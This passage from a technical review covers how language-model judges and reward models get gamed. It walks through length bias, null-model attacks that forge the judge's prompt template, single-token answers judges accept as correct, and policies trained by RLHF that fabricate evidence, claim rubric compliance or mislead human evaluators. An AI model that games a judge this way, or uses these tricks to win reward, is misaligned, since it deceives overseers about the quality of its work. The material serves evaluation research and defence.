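Suppose a model has a strength of −0.4 relative to the baseline, a length coefficient of 1 and an instruction term of zero. When its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.76 and the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.36), or 59%. If the two answers were the same length, the chance would be logistic(−0.4), or 40%.

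After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same requests for brevity and detail. An older GPT-4 that gave short answers rose 20 places on the leaderboard. A version of the open model Mistral that combined preference training with best-of-16 selection and wrote long answers fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider such losses consistent with developers of open models having exploited the judge's bias toward long answers.

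The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Length control can itself be exploited. Someone gaming the benchmark can cut all the bad answers down to a few characters and leave the best ones at full length. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts that the model would do well at equal length. This trick raised the win rate of a doctored GPT-4 from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced that to 12.2%, still more than three times the uninflated rate. Giving the same empty answer to every prompt can also defeat length control.

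### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's voters also prefer longer answers, according to *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the group that ran the site. This makes agreement with Chatbot Arena weaker evidence.

The Arena computes its ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength $\beta$ and predicts that A beats B with probability logistic($\beta_A-\beta_B$). LMSYS added four features to the regression: the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature $k$, the regression uses the relative difference

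$$z_k=\text{normalize}\left(\frac{a_k-b_k}{a_k+b_k}\right)$$

between the two answers. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens thus count as nearly equal, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens are far apart. The prediction becomes

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\text{logistic}\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k g_k z_k\Big)$$

and the new ranking uses only the strengths $\beta$.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If normalizing means scaling each feature to a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival wins about 56% of the time. Scores on the leaderboard were close enough for this small edge to change the rankings. With all four features controlled, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

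These voters were people, so replacing a language-model judge with humans can't alone remove the preference for length. A judge's agreement with these voters also doesn't prove that the judge rewards substance. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between the preferences of language-model judges and more concrete measures of alignment.

### What the corrections remove

In both regressions, the coefficient for length includes the effect of anything that correlates with length and isn't in the equation. The same thing happened with lists in the Arena data when LMSYS left out length and controlled only for markdown. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031, because answers with lists tend to be long. If answers with more useful content also tend to be long, the coefficient for length will include the effect of that content. LMSYS gives worked-out reasoning as an example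 of something that can make an answer both longer and better, and warns that its analysis can't separate the two.

In the tenant example, a model could therefore lose points for mentioning the small-claims court. The method assumes that one wants to compare answers as if they had the same length, and Dubois and colleagues list this assumption among its limitations. It is sensible for a leaderboard that developers are gaming with verbosity, but not when the user needed the extra paragraph.

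Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data used to train a reward model so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, the correlation between the model's scores and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but its accuracy on held-out preferences also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, where chance is 50%. Another change to the training cut the correlation to 0.35 with accuracy at 62.5%, so reducing the correlation does not always lower accuracy. None of their interventions worked on all three datasets.

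A correction also adjusts only for the features it includes. Interconnects' newsletter post *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined GPT-4o-mini's contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and pointed to both GPT-4o-mini's distinctive lists and Claude's excessive refusals. LMSYS mentions refusal words as a possible feature but did not include them in the first version of its correction. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added the number of emojis and a five-step sentiment scale from very negative to very positive, after newer models had become more emotionally expressive.

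### Self-praise in rubric-based training

Models can learn to exploit rubrics too, even though no criterion has to mention length or tone. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model with more than 10,000 rubrics and found that it quickly learned to exploit particular criteria without really improving. They examined answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks into categories, and wrote another rubric that penalized them. In their framework, failing such a rubric can cancel the reward from all the others. They credit this rubric with preventing sudden jumps in reward and allowing longer training runs.

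In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models on science questions, with the larger Qwen3-32B grading the answers against rubrics. Before reinforcement learning, one policy had learned to imitate answers from a teacher model that could see the rubric. As training went on, it increasingly claimed to have met the criteria instead of meeting them. Asked to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a standard result in statistical physics, it described a derivation, said that the answer was factual and at least 7,000 words long, and ended "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks, but gave 0.648 to another policy's answer that supplied actual formulas.

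A keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of the answers the first policy gave after 600 steps of reinforcement learning. Wang, Shi and colleagues had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for claims alone and to quote the text that met each criterion. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. By step 600, the judge under its original instructions was also giving full marks to all eight answers in 41.2% of the groups, so its rubric score no longer separated good answers from bad ones in those groups.

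The other policy trained on answers it wrote itself, and the teacher, again given the rubric, supplied probabilities for each next word. The search flagged only 1.7% of this policy's answers, and its average score fell from 0.894 to 0.889. That drop may understate the exploitation, because unflagged answers kept their original scores and the search would have missed any exploit without the keywords. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini graded every answer to a set of held-out questions, with instructions to ignore unsupported claims. The two training methods scored much closer together there, at 0.815 and 0.829 for the 7-billion-parameter model, so the first method doesn't always produce a collapse to 0.404.

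The self-praise may have started with the teacher, whose instructions were to maximize the rubric score without mentioning the rubric. Wang, Shi and colleagues think some of its answers may still have contained claims of compliance, which the student copied and reinforcement learning then rewarded. In another run, they asked the teacher for a complete answer and left out the instruction to maximize the score. The policy then learned to write outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" and discuss the performance implications but did neither itself, and the judge gave it 30 points out of 30. By the end of that run, a search for lists of such instructions flagged 42.6% of the answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

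## Can an empty or constant answer win?

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models", programs that return the same text whatever the user asks, and scored them on three benchmarks with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The text had nothing to do with the questions, so a human rater would not prefer it.

The three benchmarks were AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard-Auto. Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 difficult prompts, and its judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4. The imagined cheater could query the judge and knew its prompt template, but had no access to its weights and had not seen the benchmarks' questions.

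The researchers used ChatGPT to help write simple persuasive texts that claimed to be accurate and complete, or that asked for a high rating. These texts had win rates below 1% on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, although similar self-praise later received full marks from Qwen3-32B.

### A forged comparison

Text that imitated the format of the judge's prompt did work. A judge receives the instructions, the question and both answers as one long string, with only headings and punctuation to show where each part begins and ends. GPT-4 Turbo misread part of the null model's answer as a new comparison, with a new question and two blank answers. When two answers were identical, it tended to choose the first, which the forged labels assigned to the null model. The researchers arranged the text so that it also won when the benchmark swapped the order of the real answers.

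This handwritten text had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8% on AlpacaEval. The researchers then added a string of tokens in front of it and used random search to improve the string. At each step, a program changed the string, checked how likely the judge was to pick the null model across several questions with the two answers shown in both orders, and kept the best version. The AlpacaEval search took 384 steps and used ten questions from UltraFeedback, a public dataset.

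| Benchmark | Handwritten text | After the search | Best verified model, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 59.5% | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The length correction raised the null model's win rate by almost ten points because the model's text was shorter than the baseline's answers.

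The text was written without using any of the 805 AlpacaEval questions. It probably transferred so well because it targeted the template, which is the same for every question. But each benchmark has its own template, and the researchers wrote a separate version of the text for each.

Random search failed against GPT-4 Turbo unless it was combined with the forged comparison. With Llama 3 models as judges, the handwritten text won only 2.9% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.4% with the 70-billion one, but a longer search of 8,192 steps raised these figures to 95.4% and 95.1%. Zheng, Pang and colleagues suggest that the Llama models were harder to fool by hand because they were worse at following instructions. The larger Llama model agreed with the majority of human raters on 68.8% of AlpacaEval comparisons, and GPT-4 did so on 69.2%, so their agreement with people did not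 indicate that they would fail in different ways.

### Defences against the null model

One possible defence is to keep the judge's real template secret and publish only paraphrases. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite AlpacaEval's template four times, ran the search on the rewrites, and tested the result on the official template with the smaller Llama 3 as the judge. The null model still won 92.1% of the time after length control.

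They also tried a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. They used GPT-2 to measure perplexity in short windows, and set the threshold at the highest value among GPT-4 Turbo's own answers so that the filter would accept all of them. The handwritten text also passed the filter.

A leaderboard could catch a null model much more easily by checking whether a submission gives the same answer to every question. That check would miss a cheater who adds the forged text to the end of real answers. When the researchers did this with answers from GPT-3.5, the win rate started higher than the null model's, and the search raised it above 90%. They describe their work as a proof of concept and expect that a determined cheater could use a language model to write something less conspicuous.

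Reinforcement learning is unlikely to find this trick, because a policy would hardly ever imitate the judge's template by chance. It would be much more likely to output a single colon.

### The training run that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem by accident while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared each reply with the reference and answered yes or no, and the 7B model received a reward for each yes. The replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply, even though training included a small KL penalty.

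The researchers then gave the finished policy 5,000 other questions. For 94% of them, its whole answer was "Thought Process:", and most of the other answers were sentences such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these answers correct.

To see how common the flaw was, they tested ten such replies on a dozen judges. Four were single characters: a space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were reasoning openers, which announce a solution without giving any of it, and included the word "Solution" in four languages. The questions came from five benchmarks, three of them in mathematics, and the judges always saw the reference answer.

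The table shows the results for six general-purpose judges alongside their accuracy on VerifyBench, a public test of how well a judge compares ordinary answers with references. The false-positive rate is the share of questions on which the judge accepted the reply as correct.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | False-positive rate, average | False-positive rate, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95.70% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
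| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.00% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.30% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.15% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3-70B | 92.50% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.05% | 12.6% | 31.0% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate on ordinary answers, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts more than four times as many non-answers.

Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-4o has a false-positive rate of up to 35% on punctuation alone, and give the colon as their example. In their detailed results, that figure is for a blank space, which GPT-4o accepted as correct on 35.9% of questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. It accepted a colon on 24.4% of them.

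The rates also vary a lot between subjects. GPT-4o accepted the colon on only 1.0% of problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted the blank space on 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of high-school problems. It accepted the blank space on none of the 6,000 questions in a general-knowledge set, so a developer who checked it only on general knowledge would have missed this failure.

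### Why an accurate judge can miss a non-answer

A judge's accuracy figure covers only the kinds of answer in the test, and models hardly ever answer a maths problem with just a colon. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) sampled 174,760 answers to maths problems from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and searched them for 14 kinds of non-answer, including lone symbols, reasoning openers and bare claims to be correct. It found 19 such answers, or about one in 9,200.

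At that rate, a judge could accept every non-answer and lose only about 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Lyu and colleagues tested six judges on a balanced set of right and wrong answers from their own policy and measured accuracies between 93% and 99%. Several of these judges accepted some non-answers on more than half of the problems.

Training data has the same gap, because developers who fine-tune a judge usually collect answers from a working model and label them right or wrong. Most of the wrong answers are therefore real attempts with a mistake in them. The judge learns to spot a wrong number but gets little training on answers that contain no number.

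Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models sometimes accept a blank reply because they solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the reply. The researchers had occasionally seen Claude Sonnet 4 do this. To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving the judge with only the reply and the reference. Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so solving the problem can't be the whole explanation.

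The rate also does not rise steadily with the size of the judge. In the Qwen2.5 family, it was lowest at 0.5 billion parameters, but that model judged ordinary answers hardly better than chance. The rate rose at 1.5 to 3 billion, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

### Retraining the judge on truncated answers

The missing examples are easy to produce, so Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 of them to an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. For each one, they took a question from the set and asked GPT-4o-mini to solve it step by step. They kept only the first sentence of the solution, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average", and labelled it wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples and called the resulting judges Master-RMs.

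The smaller judge accepted the ten test replies 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst. For the larger judge, the figures were 0.8% and 5.4%. None of the ten appeared in the added examples, so the judges had learned something more general than a list of forbidden strings. Training on first sentences also carried over to replies made of punctuation.

The extra examples account for only part of the improvement, though. An earlier judge, built from the same 7-billion-parameter model with the original 160,000 examples, already had an average rate of 1.1%, against 12.6% for the model before any judge training. The truncated answers helped most where the earlier judge's rate was highest, at 11.5%. Adding them did little harm elsewhere. The smaller Master-RM scored 94.45% on VerifyBench, against 95.00% for the earlier judge, but it scored higher on a harder version of the test, with 84.4%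 against 82.5%.

Two popular ways of making a judge more careful, having it reason before answering and taking a majority vote over five verdicts, were less reliable. With both, Qwen2.5-72B's average rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Voting can be expected to make errors more frequent when a judge is usually wrong. If the judge accepts a blank answer 80% of the time and its verdicts are independent, the majority of five will accept the blank 94% of the time.

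Blocking the known strings would not work for long either. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million sentences and words for ones similar in meaning to their openers. One result, "Let's do this step by step.", was accepted by GPT-4o on half of the GSM8K questions. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) used the judges' own word predictions to generate candidates, and found short strings that fooled six open models more often than the ten known replies did. A near-zero rate on those ten is therefore good evidence that a judge resists them and close variants, but weaker evidence that it resists untried strings.

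### Leaderboards and judges since then

According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a summary of the project's code, version 2.0 of Arena-Hard-Auto has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, and can adjust scores for style. The new prompts don't protect against the 2024 text, because its makers never saw the old ones. Style control might help a short text, as length control did on AlpacaEval. The newer judges may well reject the 2024 text, but a cheater who can query them can run a new search against them.

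*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) presents a checklist for developers of AI-agent benchmarks, along with BenchJack, an agent that automates the checks. BenchJack reads a benchmark's code and finds where the evaluator handles material that the tested agent controls. It then lists the likely flaws and writes an exploit that the developer can run. A judge's template is one place where the evaluator handles such material, because it puts the submission's text straight into the judge's prompt. Running a few null models before launch would be a low-effort version of the same audit for a judge-based leaderboard.

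Some models from 2026 still accept near-empty answers. Lyu and colleagues tested judges with 14 kinds of non-answer, most of them a single fixed string, on 471 maths problems with reference answers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7% of the problems, although it was instructed to reject nonsensical answers. It accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% and almost never accepted any other string. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no string on more than 1.5% of the problems, and xVerify-0.5B-I, a small model built for checking answers, accepted none on more than 0.4%.

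Qwen3.6 accepted the brace even though its prompt left out the question, as Zhao and colleagues recommend for mathematics. Leaving out the question is therefore not a dependable defence, and the model can't have accepted the brace as a result of solving the problem itself. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, also judging without the question, accepted "Thought process:" on 12.1% of MATH problems in the study by Zhao and colleagues, but on 86% of the 471 problems under the prompt that Lyu and colleagues used. The two sets of problems differ, but the wording of the prompt probably accounts for much of the gap, so a developer needs to test a judge with the exact prompt that will be used to assign rewards.

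Lyu and colleagues ran Qwen3.6 with its reasoning mode off and used only open models as judges, so their results provide little evidence about the strongest closed models. A judge that accepts a lone brace as an answer most of the time may still do no harm in training if the policy never gives that answer.

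## How do systems learn to make wrong answers convincing?

A lone colon can fool a judge but wouldn't fool a person. Other wrong answers can fool both, because they read like good ones.

Suppose the tenant's landlord has 30 days to return the deposit. One assistant writes that the landlord has 60 days and, two sentences later, that he has 14, so its reply is visibly wrong. Another misremembers the law and writes "60 days" in a clear, well-organized reply, so the tenant believes it. A third was trained against a judge that gives higher scores to replies with legal references, and it learned to support its wrong deadline with an invented section number. In this case, optimization made the wrong answer more persuasive.

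To tell whether errors are accidental or a product of optimization, researchers need to show the same reader wrong answers from before and after training and check whether the reader accepts more of the later ones. Reading a single reply is not enough. The reader can be a user, a model judge, or an agent reviewing its own earlier reports.

### Why plausibility pays

Suppose that a policy gets a share $c$ of its answers right, and that a reader accepts a share $t$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The reader then approves

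$$c\,t+(1-c)\,f$$

of all answers. With $c$ at 50%, $t$ at 80% and $f$ at 40%, approval is 60%. The policy can reach 70% by getting three quarters of its answers right. It can also reach 70% without a single extra right answer, if its wrong answers become convincing enough to raise $f$ to 60%.

Training follows whichever route is easier to find. If the reader can check an answer quickly, for example by running a full set of tests on a program, $f$ stays near zero regardless of how the answer looks. If checking takes much longer than reading, the wording can change $f$ a lot. Wang and colleagues point out that a reader who can't follow the steps may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

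The policy's incentive to answer correctly also weakens. Correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of approval by $t-f$, which falls from 40 percentage points to 20 in this example. If $f$ reached $t$, correcting an answer would no longer raise its chance of approval.

### Wrong answers that people approved

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made this before-and-after comparison with human readers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a policy against a reward model that predicts people's verdicts.

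In one task, a policy answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. The evaluators, 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork, could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a policy wrote programs for difficult coding problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts.

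The story policy was trained against either a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments or one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming policy was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts by evaluators | Wrong answers accepted |
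|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. The evaluators also kept up their effort, using their full three minutes on the stories and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained policy. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

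The evaluators were people, so these percentages are not direct evidence about model judges, but the same incentive applies to any judge that lacks the time or information to check an answer. The evaluators also took no part in the training. The policies had learned to satisfy either a reward model or two tests, and their answers persuaded people as well. A human check after training may therefore share the training judge's weaknesses.

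### What the trained policies did

Wen and colleagues examined the arguments and programs that had misled people. The story policy had invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsense or had nothing to do with the answer. After training, the invented evidence made sense and supported the answer. Asked about funding for open-access journals, the policy made up quotations with named researchers and national savings in the billions. An evaluator agreed because of the "statement and statistics". In other cases the policy quoted real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, which is harder to catch because the quotations do appear in the text.

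The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, an argument might start by supporting answer A and end by supporting B, and evaluators noticed. After training, the arguments supported one answer throughout, and their errors were more often subtle mistakes about cause and effect.

The wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. Many passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier program passed 58.3%, yet it was the earlier program that failed the evaluator's first test. The trained policy also made fewer of the obvious mistakes people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

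### A dispute about the set-up

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) argues that bugs caused much of this. The code cut each story to 482 tokens before passing it to the policy, so the policy usually lacked the information needed to determine the answer. The reward models weren't given the story at all. Before reinforcement learning began, the released policy answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

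Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Arena-based reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a policy that could read it, and had the policy reason before answering. The proxy score and true accuracy rose together. When they cut the story again, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall during training, so the cuts alone can't account for the original result. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the other two policies.

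In a reply, the original team says that cutting long texts is common in training, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long article. They still describe the effect as unintended.

The story experiments are best read as an extreme case, because a policy that can't find the answer, trained by a judge that can't check it, has little to learn except how to sound right. A developer whose judge never sees the source documents might create similar conditions, but the results don't show how often policies learn this from a well-informed judge. The programming result is more reliable. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but said they would be "somewhat surprised" if such flaws explained most of the effect.

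People can also learn which sources to distrust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models were very effective at persuading people of false answers to science questions. When participants got outside feedback on the answers, they relied more on an assistant with a good record than on one with a bad record. A model judge that scores each answer in a fresh prompt has no record of how accurate a source has been.

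### Rhetoric and explanations in front of model judges

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested whether rhetoric alone can raise the score a model judge gives. They had GPT-4o write wrong solutions to problems from six maths benchmarks, and 14 judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5. They then added seven kinds of persuasive language without changing the mathematics. For example, they claimed that the judge had approved such reasoning before (consistency), asked it to reward the writer's effort (reciprocity), or said that a mathematician had checked the solution (authority).

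The detailed results cover four judges on six benchmarks, or 24 combinations. Reciprocity raised the average score in 23 of them, consistency in 22, authority in 18 and an appeal to pity in only seven. These counts include very small increases. The largest rise from a single technique was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average for one benchmark went from 3.88 to 4.19. The appeal to authority lowered GPT-4o's scores on five of the six benchmarks, and a claim that most people agreed lowered them on all six.

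The scores without any rhetoric are arguably more worrying. The four judges gave the wrong solutions average scores of 2.58 to 4.40 out of 5, perhaps because many steps were right. Still, under GRPO a difference of even a tenth of a point can matter when the answers are otherwise equally good.

Combining two persuasion techniques raised scores further. With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge, appealing to both consistency and the judge's identity as a logical model raised scores by 5.8% to 10.6%. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion helped against only some techniques. Asking the judge to reason first tended to make matters worse, because its reasoning often included the persuasive language. Invented policies and answers that include their own assessments can also mislead judges trained to reason.

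According to Hwang and colleagues, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) found that fake citations can influence a model judge. Unlike a bare appeal to authority, an invented reference looks like evidence, and a judge without search tools can't look it up.

A plausible explanation may do more damage than flattery, and nobody has to add it on purpose. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges whether an answer about an image was right, changing only the accompanying text.

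| Text with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| Plain explanation | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4% | 88.3% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 87.4% |

The judges accepted more answers, both right and wrong, and their ability to tell the two apart did not clearly change. On these averages, a policy that is right half the time could raise its approval rate from 67% to 79% just by adding plain explanations. Because the judges also accepted more right answers, their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, too little to make the problem obvious.

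To make a wrong answer convincing, an explanation has to fit it. Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made all 14 stricter. Among 41 persuasion techniques, the ones that sounded most persuasive worked no better than the rest. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with an explanation, although Luna was misled on a separate set of images.

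*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found a similar pattern when models faced objections to their own answers. Objections with more reasoning changed more answers, whether or not the reasoning was correct. Models also corrected more wrong answers when an objection included full reasoning than when it only gave a different answer, so a judge that ignored explanations would lose useful information.

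### Training a policy to persuade a model

These experiments with model judges change the text but don't train a policy. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train small Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. In each game, the prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a juror, played by the larger model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of convicting, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

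Against a juror who started at 10%, the average increase went from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The prosecutors made about one claim per game that the evidence didn't support before training, and more than six after 100 training steps. Unsupported claims also became more common in conversations about house sales and nutrition, which were not part of the training.

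The experiment measures false support for a conclusion, not the acceptance of wrong answers, because this juror was asked to form a belief rather than grade answers, and a conviction could be the right verdict. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B also counted the invented claims, under a separate prompt, so the exact numbers depend on how that model interpreted the evidence.

The reward did not depend on whether the persuasion was honest. Wei and colleagues compared persuasion strategies across 8,800 games and found that logical argument, like fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure, was among those most closely associated with a change in the juror's belief.

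The prosecutors did not necessarily mean to deceive. Wei and colleagues asked the same models whether the evidence supported claims that the prosecutors had invented. As training went on, the models wrongly accepted more of a fixed set of these claims. They also did worse when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately. Wei and colleagues conclude that some inventions were deceptive and others were mistakes that the model didn't recognize. The test gives better evidence of the mistakes, because a model that spots a false claim when asked may not have recognized it while writing.

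Extra training brought the models close to perfect accuracy at spotting dishonest or coercive strategies, but they used about as many as before. Penalizing each such strategy worked better, reducing their number after 200 steps by 56.7% in the smaller model and 55.3% in the larger one. Most of the reduction was in pressure on the juror, and less was in distortion. With the penalty, the prosecutors' persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter. The penalty also makes the detection model part of the training judge, so a policy could learn to evade it.

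### Prover-verifier games

Another approach is to train a policy to write answers that a weaker judge can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. A policy called the "prover" writes solutions, and a smaller model called the "verifier" scores them. The prompt assigns the prover either a helpful role, in which it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, or a sneaky role, in which it should write wrong solutions that convince the verifier.

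The training alternates:

1. The verifier learns to rank correct solutions above wrong ones, using known answers.
2. The prover trains against that verifier in both roles.
3. Both models go back to their starting weights, the prover's new solutions join the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for solutions to the same problem in the same role. The prover's reward is

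$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the solution fits the role}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0\end{cases}$$

A helpful prover loses reward for writing a convincing wrong solution, while ordinary training against a judge would reward it for doing so. In the sneaky role, the prover produces the convincing errors that a judge's training data usually lacks.

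Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more steps to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored as highly as correct ones. Kirchner and colleagues also trained separate attackers. After the initial round, none of these succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier one hundredth of the prover's size, but a verifier one thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until round four. Training was unstable with a much smaller verifier, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust.

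To test whether people benefited, Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the prover only for correct answers had made its solutions harder to judge, and late in that training they were largely unintelligible. When the prover was trained with the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds, and by the end they judged them as well as they judged the starting model's. People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The game therefore also produces a model that is good at writing subtle mistakes, which could help train critics but would be a bad model to release.

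The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only to be correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, against 80% for the other model. They found the same kind of loss in a small rerun with different models, where their version of the original game reached 22.3% accuracy and a model trained only for correctness reached 57.0%. They note that the prover had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may account for part of the gap.

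Kim and Lee's remedy splits the work between two models. A solver trains only to get answers right, and a translator then rewrites each solution so that the verifier can check it, without changing the answer. The translator loses reward if it makes a wrong answer convincing. This kept accuracy at 56.9%, nearly eliminating the accuracy loss, which supports the earlier finding about that loss. Kim and Lee noticed that the translated solutions became shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people could check them more easily.

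Both versions of the game need known answers, which most requests lack, and both used only grade-school maths problems. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned on problems with known answers will carry over to tasks without them, but they didn't test this.

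## Which of a judge's flaws does training find, and when?

A judge can have many flaws, but a policy trained against it usually exploits only one or two, and testing the judge alone doesn't reveal which. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested a small judge and a version they had fine-tuned from it. The original judge accepted symbol-only answers 23.6% of the time and gibberish 20.8% of the time. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers, and it accepted symbol-only answers 29.5% of the time and gibberish 10.6% of the time.

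Huang, Zeng and colleagues then used each judge to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on maths problems. A program checked every answer first, and the judge assessed only those the program rejected. After about 450 steps against the fine-tuned judge, the reward jumped without a matching improvement in the scores from GPT-4o, the reference judge, and training later collapsed. The policy was answering with a lone opening brace or long stretches of gibberish. The policy trained against the original judge never did this, although that judge had accepted gibberish twice as often. They suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit the original judge, but both runs started from the same model, so the model's strength can't be the whole explanation.

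### Exposure

GRPO can reinforce a non-answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates and call the result exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\,\hat p\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

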